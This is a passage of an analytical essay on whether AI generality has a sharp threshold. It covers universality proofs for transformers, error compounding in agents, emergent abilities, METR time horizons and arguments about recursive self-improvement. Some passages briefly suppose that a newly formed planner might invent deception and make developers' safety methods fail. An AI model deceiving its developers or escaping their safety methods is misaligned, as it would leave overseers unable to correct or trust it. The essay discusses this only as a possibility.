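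He then argues that every capable agent must be general in the same way. An agent's mind is smaller than the world around it, so the agent has to work with summaries of the world. It can't know in advance what kinds of object those summaries will contain, because it can't learn anything from particle physics about what geopolitics will be like. It therefore needs to be able to model anything.

In the comments on the post, Ruthenis adds that universality is not enough. A system also needs a planning algorithm that can use any new concept as soon as the system has formed it, and he reserves the term "general intelligence" for this planner. His example is a person who has forgotten everything about tic-tac-toe, reads the rules, and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects the person to win easily. They could see from the rules that the centre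 square is valuable, without playing a single game even in their head. In his view, an animal has to learn from experience, for example by tasting a new fruit to find out whether it is good.

Ruthenis thought the language models of 2023 had no such planner. If a prompt defines the nonsense word "vulpnftj" as −1, a model can correctly add 3 to it. He believed the model did this by filling a blank in a template learned in training, and that a vast collection of such templates explained its other abilities.

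The argument from universality to understanding is weak. A patient clerk with pen and paper can carry out the steps of any program, and in that sense people are universal. But the clerk may finish without knowing what the program was for. Ruthenis says that the planner, which is supposed to supply the understanding, is binary because it requires universality, which is binary. That doesn't follow, because an ability that comes in degrees can have a binary requirement. For example, people play the violin with different degrees of skill, though playing requires a violin, which a person either has or doesn't.

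### When the mechanism forms and when its effects show

Ruthenis expects the mechanism of general intelligence to form in a system some time before it makes the system powerful. Humans, for example, had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations. In an AI system, a new planner might have little computing power at first, and older habits might often override it.

Such a system would behave almost exactly like one without a planner. Developers who experimented on it would learn mainly about its older parts, so their safety methods could fail once the planner took control. Ruthenis also suspects that the planner might become dominant within a few training steps of appearing, because today's models already have far more computing power than he thinks a minimal planner needs.

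The distinction makes his thesis more plausible, since a new mechanism rarely works well immediately, but also harder to test. Ruthenis accepts that it is hard to distinguish a weak general intelligence from a very large set of templates by behaviour alone. In 2023, he took the lack of scientific breakthroughs by language models as some evidence that they were not general. OpenAI's proof resolving a problem that had been open for 80 years weakens that evidence. But he had already argued that a model might make a discovery without forming any new concepts, by combining distant ideas that no single human knows all of.

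He proposed a test that could count against his view. Researchers would train a model only on text from before a certain date, then guide it through later discoveries in an obscure branch of mathematics. Each discovery would be a small step, but the model could not reach the end of the series in one step, so it would have to build on concepts it had just invented. If models got gradually further along the series as they improved, that would be evidence against a sharp threshold.

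### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He compares this to other jumps to universality, in which a system developed for limited purposes came to cover a whole domain. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols as numbers get larger, while ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number.

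Deutsch argues from the universality of computation that our brains could compute anything an alien's brain can, given enough time and notes. Only speed or memory could limit our ability to follow an alien's explanation, and computers can give us more of both. On this view, no machine could have a higher kind of mind than ours. An artificial explainer would be a person, with a person's capacity for good and harm. Deutsch can therefore accept a binary threshold without sharing Ruthenis's fear of what lies beyond it.

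His argument has the same gap, because the clerk could carry out the alien's reasoning without understanding it. Being able to follow an explanation also doesn't guarantee being able to find one. Mathematicians can take centuries to discover a proof that they can then check in weeks. A machine that found explanations much faster than people do could have a decisive advantage, even if people could eventually follow them all.

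### A low threshold that animals may have crossed

Most of the debate under Ruthenis's post is with the commenter cfoster0, who accepts the threshold in computing but thinks it is too low to matter. cfoster0 argues that combining a memory with finite-state control is enough to cross it, and that many animals plausibly have both. The neural networks of 1995 may have crossed it too. After that, a system improves by getting more memory and better algorithms, both of which come in degrees. Ordinary computers crossed the threshold decades ago, and researchers have combined them with planning algorithms in many ways without producing any great jump in capability.

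Ruthenis replied that if a general planner could work in networks as small as those of 1995, people would have discovered it by hand and would be using it in everything from calculators to image recognition. He thinks the planner becomes useful only when it has a detailed model of the world. But cfoster0 had not claimed that crossing the threshold makes anything easy. It is simple to build a machine that follows Rule 110, but very hard to find a starting pattern that makes it do something useful.

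They also disagreed about what separates humans from other animals. cfoster0 thought language and culture were enough to explain the difference. Ruthenis replied that a species can't have language and culture without the planner, so the two explanations are equivalent. If he defines the planner that way, no evidence about animals could favour his account over cfoster0's.

### What the world would look like without a threshold

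cfoster0 asked Ruthenis what he would expect to observe if there were no sharp threshold of generality. Ruthenis answered that animals would have much more varied kinds of intelligence. We might often see octopuses carry out a series of actions that benefited them and be permanently unable to work out why it succeeded. People would be worse at applying what they know to new situations, and much of the universe would be beyond our understanding. Instead, we can usually explain what an animal is doing, and he has yet to hear of anything in nature that people cannot model at all.

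cfoster0 replied that animals and the universe did baffle people at first, and that we came to understand them gradually, as each generation added to what earlier ones had learned. Another commenter made the more basic point that we don't know what we don't know. This is a problem for the claim about the universe, because people might never notice what they were unable to conceive of. It is less of a problem for the octopuses, whose unexplained success would be visible. But a mind with broad but limited abilities might also be able to understand an octopus, so the absence of baffling animals is only slight evidence that our own abilities have no limit.

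### Smooth progress towards a binary property

A further objection is that a system's abilities need not jump when it becomes universal, even if universality is binary. One commenter expects the variables that lead to universality, such as the complexity and generality of the rules a system has learned, to grow fairly smoothly, and the system to become universal when they pass some level. The commenter thought the language models of 2023 might already have passed that level.

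Another commenter offered a geometric series as an analogy. If r is at least 0 and less than 1, the sum

a + ar + ar² + ar³ + … = a / (1 − r).

| r | Sum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2a |
| 0.6 | 2.5a |
| 0.8 | 5a |
| 0.9 | 10a |
| 1 | infinite |

The sum changes from finite to infinite at exactly r = 1, but it rises faster and faster as r increases steadily toward 1. The model of skills passed from one generation to the next has the same formula and the same kind of threshold.

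Ruthenis replied that a universal system can keep building new concepts on earlier ones without outside correction, so its progress would become self-reinforcing. The first commenter agreed that such a feedback loop could exist, but said that others would already be running by then, such as AI systems helping researchers build better AI, and saw no reason why the new one should be much stronger. Ruthenis thought it would be, because thinking is faster than experimenting. AI systems that predict how proteins fold have beaten the best methods people devised, which he took as a sign that existing data contain the answers to many open questions.

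### LeCun, Hassabis and the number of possible functions

Universality was also central to the December 2025 argument in which Demis Hassabis accused Yann LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. LeCun used chess as an example of how specialised humans are, saying that people play it badly because they lack the memory to explore many possible moves. According to The Decoder, Hassabis called both the brain and AI foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) "approximate Turing Machines". He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

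LeCun then called the disagreement largely semantic, in a follow-up reported by the trading platform Webull. He accepted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said it is highly inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

Counting shows why the fraction is so small. A yes-or-no function of n bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs. Each input can have either answer, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different functions. There are only 2^1,000 descriptions of 1,000 bits, so at most 2^1,000 devices can be described completely in that length, and each device computes one function.

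| Input bits | Possible functions | Most that 1,000-bit devices could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | all |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | all |
| 9 | 2^512 | all |
| 10 | 2^1,024 | 1 in 17 million |
| 11 | 2^2,048 | 1 in 2^1,048 |
| 20 | 2^1,048,576 | 1 in 2^1,047,576 |

A brain takes far more than 1,000 bits to describe, but it also has many more inputs. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort its signals into two classes. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and 32 bits describe each one, there can be at most 2^(3.2 quadrillion) different brains. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent for the ways to sort signals has more than 300,000.

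None of this contradicts universality. A universal machine can compute any function of ten bits with a program that lists all 1,024 answers, and most of these functions have no program much shorter than the list. Hassabis allows for this when he assumes enough memory.

The counting argument is correct, but it applies equally to every physical device, so it can't be used to tell whether a human is more general than a chimpanzee or a calculator. Nearly all the functions it counts are random lists of answers that nobody would ever need. LeCun's own proposal leaves these functions out. He, Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can fill the gaps where humans are incapable.

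Hassabis called foundation models approximate Turing machines. Only a month later, at Davos, he said that current systems were far from human-level AGI, Fortune reported. If he is right about both, a system can be approximately universal and still lack most of what people want from general intelligence.

### Are language models universal?

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads a limited stretch of text, called its context window, and produces the next token (a word or part of one). Software then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Whether this process can run any program depends on what researchers assume about the context window, the software and the precision of the model's arithmetic.

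Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision can run any program if its context window is long enough. In their proof, the window acts as a queue: the model reads the oldest token and adds a new one at the end. The window's length must be proportional to the memory the program needs. The method is slow because the number of tokens grows with the program's steps multiplied by its memory. A program that takes a million steps and uses 1,000 memory cells could need about a billion tokens.

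Li and Wang simplified how a transformer decides which earlier tokens to use. Their model uses only the tokens with the highest score, whereas real models use a formula called softmax that gives every token some weight. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved universality with softmax in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, but their fully general result requires giving the model information about how far apart tokens are.

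Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most such proofs describe a family of models rather than a single one. If the window or the precision has to grow with the input, each input length needs a different model. Similarly, matching brackets at every depth would take a family of finite-state machines, one for each maximum depth, because no single machine can handle them all. Cui and colleagues therefore keep the model fixed and ask what the software does when the text no longer fits in the window.

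| What the software does | What the whole system can do |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a summary | No more than a finite-state machine |
| Moves the window along and adds one token per step | Any program whose memory is proportional to the input |
| Moves the window along and adds one or two tokens per step | Any program |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Any program |

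A chatbot that only summarises its earlier text therefore can't match brackets nested to unlimited depth, however good the underlying model is. But if the software can run programs in a language such as Python, the whole system is universal even if the model is useless.

The one-or-two-token result comes from Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini's *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). They repeatedly showed a model the first two symbols of a sequence, moved along by one symbol and added the model's output to the end. If the model always writes one symbol, the sequence never gets longer and the system's memory is limited, but if it can sometimes write two, the sequence can grow and the system can be universal. They reduced a universal Turing machine to 2,027 rules of this kind and wrote a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly.

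This is a striking result about a real model, but it provides almost no evidence about how intelligent Gemini is, because a printed table with 2,027 rows could have done Gemini's part of the work.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, show that a single transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length. When the input gets very long, rounding makes the codes for different positions repeat, and some weights become so small that the computer treats them as zero. Even with perfect precision, each earlier token has less influence on the output as the input grows. For a transformer with two layers, their upper limit on this influence falls by a factor of 500 when the text grows from 1,000 tokens to a million. They also prove that an agent that combines transformers with a memory and simple tools can run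 any program.

These proofs concern what some transformer could do, not what training produces. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. It also notes that a transformer won't necessarily learn to do this.

### Universality and danger

For the second demand, universality supplies a threshold with a known location and a proven mechanism. Mathematicians can explain exactly why a small addition, such as a second counter or an occasional second output symbol, changes what the machine can do. But the addition doesn't make the machine dangerous, since a harmless office program for tracking tasks can be universal.

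Ruthenis makes the connection to danger through his planner, arguing that a system able to invent a new field of mathematics would also have the machinery to invent deception. That may be true, but it is a claim about how closely two abilities are related, and the proofs about universal machines don't support it.

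## How gradual improvement produces sudden success

A system can start succeeding at a job quite suddenly even though its abilities have improved smoothly. Suppose an AI agent needs 100 steps to book a trip, and a single mistake ruins the booking. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes on different steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it completes half the time is

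ln 0.5 / ln p, or roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) when mistakes are rare.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

When the agent's success rate on single steps rises from 95% to 99.9%, the improvement looks minor to someone testing single steps, but someone testing only whole bookings sees a useless agent become a good one.

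Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it can complete. If four successive models make mistakes on 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% of steps, accuracy improves by less each time, but the length of task they complete half the time rises from 7 steps to 14, 27 and 55. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that scores on short tasks can make progress seem to slow down while the length of task models can complete is growing exponentially.

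The formula has no special point at 80% accuracy per step, although the paper describes the growth as sharp beyond about that level. A smooth improvement in reliability produces a separate apparent threshold for each length of job. For a job of 1,000 steps, success rises from under 1% to 90% as reliability per step goes from 99.5% to 99.99%. The 100-step booking becomes routine well before reliability reaches 99.99%.

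### When length would stop mattering

An agent can also become more reliable by catching its mistakes. If it errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, which has the same effect as raising its reliability from 99% to 99.9%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed.

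As long as a fixed share of errors escapes repair, a long enough job will still fail. For length to stop mattering, the agent would have to notice every error eventually, be able to undo it, and have as much time as it needed. Each repair would also have to introduce fewer than one new error on average. If each introduces k, the repairs add up like the geometric series in the previous section. One original error then leads to an average of 1 / (1 − k) repairs if k is less than 1, and to an infinite expected number otherwise. When k is below 1 and the other conditions hold, a job that is twice as long takes about twice as much work but is no more likely to fail.

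This would be a threshold in the full sense, because it has a scale (new errors per repair, or k), a location (one) and a mechanism. But it would apply to one kind of work, not to generality. A programmer can test code and restore an earlier version, but a sent email can't be taken back, and a bad strategy may go unnoticed for years. An agent could therefore be past the threshold in programming and far below it in diplomacy. Limited time also makes the transition less sharp, because at a k of 0.99 each original error takes about 100 repairs, and most customers would give up before those were finished.

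Voting is another way to correct errors. If three copies of an agent each get a yes-or-no step wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, so an error rate of 1% falls to 0.03%. Using more copies can make the error rate arbitrarily small if e is below one half, but voting increases the error rate if e is above one half. The calculation assumes that the copies make independent mistakes, which is doubtful for copies of one model.

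### Three things called a threshold

People use "threshold" to mean a sudden change in ability, a sudden change in outcome, or a line that an observer draws. A machine's ability changes suddenly when it gains the second counter it needs to run any program, and an agent's does when its repairs begin to remove more errors than they create. The booking agent had a sudden change only in outcome, since its ability improved gradually from 95% to 99.9%.

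Observers choose where to set a pass mark, and AI companies set similar thresholds for their models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. The threshold helps OpenAI decide which safeguards to apply, but it doesn't imply that the two models differ in kind.

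Rao's "magic threshold" sounds like a sudden jump in ability. A sudden jump in outcomes can matter just as much to the people affected, since an agent that finishes a harmful job half the time is a much bigger problem than one that finishes it once in 200 attempts. But it supports fewer conclusions. It does not show that the agent works in a new way, and it gives no reason to expect sudden success at other jobs, which have different lengths and steps.

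### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew larger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, as *Emergence* (2025) recounts. They gave models a few examples of a task and no further training. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised programming among the examples of emergent abilities.

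Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. As a model's accuracy per symbol rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A metric that gives credit for each correct symbol, or for the probability the model assigns to it, shows steady improvement in the same models.

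*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found this in practice. Nineteen models attempted puzzles that take several steps. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations scored near zero, and above that level scores rose abruptly. To predict how the five best models would do at each step, the researchers used results from the other fourteen. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last. In one set of puzzles, the last step was a simple division, which is unlikely to be a skill that only the largest models have. The researchers suggest that errors accumulated over the earlier steps, so weaker models reached the division with the wrong numbers.

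The jump still matters even if a different metric shows gradual improvement. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a metric also has to reflect what counts as mastering the task. If a bank needs an account number, one with nine of its ten digits correct is useless. Exact match is then the right metric, and the jump in success is real even though the underlying ability improved gradually.

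The same paper describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain level, even when those abilities are measured with continuous metrics.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) explains the remaining jumps differently. The researchers trained the same model design many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. Even on a continuous metric, the results fell into clusters, with some runs learning a concept and others missing it. The probability of learning it changed smoothly with scale. If 10% of small models, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones learn to count, the average rises gradually, but a developer who trains one model of each size may well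 see two failures followed by a success.

On this account, a single model's ability does jump suddenly, but averaging over many models smooths out the jump. The jump is also hard to predict from smaller models, which is why emergence first worried people. The evidence comes from toy models and from language models that the researchers partly reset and retrained, because training many large models from scratch costs too much. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that some networks reorganise internally when an ability appears. These findings all concern particular abilities, and none shows a point at which a model becomes better at everything at once.

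### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of job that AI agents can complete, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers fit a logistic curve to each agent's results, which one can write as

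chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b is how steeply success falls with task length, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. If h is four hours and b is 0.86, the agent should complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour ones.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent works on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than a colleague who already knows it. METR excludes bundles of separate problems. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system can be a long task because each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of the earlier ones.

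Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these approximate horizons:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

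The choice of 50% is a convention. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that it is a low bar, since the main problem with these systems has been reliability. In METR's 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

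### Do errors compound in real tasks?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps, as the booking example would suggest. Toby Ord modeled this precisely in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, the 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32.

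METR's measured gap of four to six times is larger than that. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later attempts to fit a more flexible curve,

chance of success = e^(−(t / s)^κ),

where s sets the scale and κ describes how the failure rate changes with length. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a lower κ means that the rate falls as tasks get longer. A κ of 0.7 would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter than the 50% one. One analysis put leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans near 0.37. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate of agents probably declines as a task goes on.

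A declining failure rate might mean that agents find and repair their early mistakes, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent never fails at half of all tasks and has a half-life of one hour on the rest. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third, although it never changes within any task.

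On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. So independent slips explain only part of GPT-5's failures. On many tasks it apparently lacked something the task required, so more attempts or a vote among copies would not have helped.

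### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version that METR (2026) released in January take people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so few tasks were left to locate its limit, and METR's confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reported in March that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the model's estimated horizon by 40%.

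Errors in the human times blur the relationship between task length and success, which makes the fitted curve too flat. For a model that solves most of the tasks, the curve then falls to 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the model's horizon. METR roughly estimates that correcting this could shorten the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. By contrast, the horizons rose by 28–47% when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out.

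The tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the small and unrepresentative sample of people behind the human completion times, and quotes METR's admission that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake. Errors compound less when an agent can try again, so its horizon will be longer than it would be in work where the first error is final.

### A break or a steady exponential?

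METR's first paper found that the horizon doubled every 207 days for models released from 2019 to March 2025, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

The line has since become steeper. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and noted that progress had involved no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up their training. Using the longer series, *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold a year since, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The change in slope is better established than the recent horizons, since the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried.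 He could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

Progress can speed up without jumping, and the evidence for even the best candidate for a jump is weak. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, the leading model two months earlier, but its confidence interval is wide enough to include no improvement. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index also shows faster progress since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR report that puts the new rate at 1.9 times the earlier one.

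The unit of measurement can create or hide a bend in a progress curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore seem to improve quickly through that range and then slow down. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

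On such a chart, a sudden gain in ability would look like a vertical step between otherwise similar models. If error correction were approaching the point where length stops mattering, the curve would bend upwards more and more steeply. Suppose the error rate per step falls from 4% to 3%, 2%, 1% and then zero in successive years. The length of task a model completes half the time would rise from 17 steps to 23, 34 and 69, and then have no limit. If the error rate instead halved every year, the line would stay straight indefinitely.

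The early part of such a bend is easy to mistake for a slightly faster exponential, so success rates on the longest tasks would be better evidence. If length had stopped mattering, success rates would level off as tasks got longer instead of continuing to fall. METR's logistic curve cannot show this because it always falls towards zero, so researchers would have to check raw success rates on tasks far longer than most of those in METR's January set.

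METR has begun to add such tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by models to be useful.

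Companies' records of real work provide another check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of research tasks AI can reliably do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. On tasks that take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

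Length therefore mattered less in October, when agents succeeded at the longer tasks 76% as often as at the shorter ones, up from 57% in March. That could be an early sign of levelling off, but ordinary progress would also raise this ratio. In Ord's original model, if one task is twice as long as another, the ratio equals the success rate on the shorter task, so it rises whenever the agent improves. The kind of work also mattered. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models.

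## Self-improvement as a threshold

OpenAI's research agents work on the systems that will produce their successors. If a successor is better at research, it can help build one that is better still. The statistician I. J. Good described an extreme case in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Good assumed that intelligence comes in amounts, which Rao disputes. A later version of the argument does not make that assumption.

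### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divided Good's reasoning into three premises: unless something prevents it, there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, then AI more intelligent than any human, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The last step needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can then build one 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the machines would be more than 100 times as intelligent as we are.

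Chalmers knew that many people deny that there is any single property called intelligence, so he restated the argument with two capacities, G and H. It then has three requirements:

1. People can create a system with more G than they have.
2. An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
3. A large enough increase in G brings an increase in H, which is some ability that we care about.

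If all three are true, G will explode and H will rise with it, unless a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop prevents this. In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. He adds that the process could in principle start well below human level, as long as the first system could improve itself or design a better one.

This argument avoids the first demand because it requires only an ability that can increase itself, so nobody has to combine programming, cooking and diplomacy into one score. It still requires a scale, because "proportionate" means nothing without one. If successive systems score 100, 110 and 121, each is 10% better than the last. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same systems score about 2, 2.04 and 2.08, and each improvement is a smaller percentage than the one before. Chalmers accepts that an argument of this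 kind will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, and asks for a measure that fits our intuitions.

The argument depends most on the second requirement, and Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis his most crucial assumption. Roman Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) records the critic Walsh's objection that the argument confuses the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence. A great chess player, for example, may have no idea how to train a better one. Yampolskiy replies by appealing to Chalmers's proof, but notes that it assumes the proportionality thesis, so it can't answer someone who doubts that thesis.

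### How feedback adds up

Chalmers considers how the thesis might fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but the total gain would be only about 21%.

If each gain produces a further gain k times as large, a first gain of 1 leads to a total gain of 1 + k + k² + …, the same series used earlier for skills passed between generations and errors introduced by repairs.

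| k | Total after 10 gains | After 50 gains | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | no limit |

When k is close to the threshold of 1, it is hard to tell which side it is on. After ten gains, the totals for k = 0.9 and k = 1.1 differ by a factor of about two and a half, which an observer might attribute to one company having more money.

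Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what determines a number of this kind, which he calls the recursive reproduction number:

R = χ × a / σ.

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this benefit that reaches the next system after testing, approval and training, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder as it progresses. If a is 3% and σ is 2% for each unit of progress, and χ is 50%, then R is 0.75. If the company then improves its testing so that χ rises to 80%, R rises to 1.2, and the company has crossed the threshold without making its model more intelligent or more general.

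Whether research passes the threshold therefore depends on the whole process, including the people and computers involved, and that process can span more than one company. Suppose there are two companies, and each gain at one leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and, through published papers or shared tools, another 0.4 times as large at its rival. Neither company passes 1 alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

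Burtsev distinguishes this feedback from the speed of progress. In his basic model, a company that doubles its research budget progresses faster without changing R, so rapid progress doesn't prove that R is above 1. A system just past the threshold may amplify its gains too slowly for anyone to notice. More research effort cannot speed up the amplification indefinitely, because each gain can't contribute to the next one until there is a successor system. R can also fall back below 1 as discoveries get harder, which would end the acceleration until somebody found a new approach.

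### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. He takes the quantity that is supposed to grow to be general intelligence. He considers doubts about that concept "well taken", but grants it for the sake of argument because he thinks the claims about growth fail anyway.

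Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on the defenders, some of whom expect growth that would reach infinity in a finite time. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 forecast that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth had fit that forecast until then, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

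Thorstad also expects research to get harder, because the easiest discoveries are made first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.

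A single bottleneck could limit self-improvement. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot be reduced, the program will never run more than ten times faster, however much engineers speed up the rest. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and physical laws limit how small a transistor can be.

His last general objection is that huge increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in performance. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in Elo ratings.

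The chess example is weaker than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio between two players' expected scores by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in that ratio. Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure that grows exponentially, and this ratio is one. But neither side should choose a measure because it gives the answer they want, so the question of which quantity should grow is harder to set aside than he suggests.

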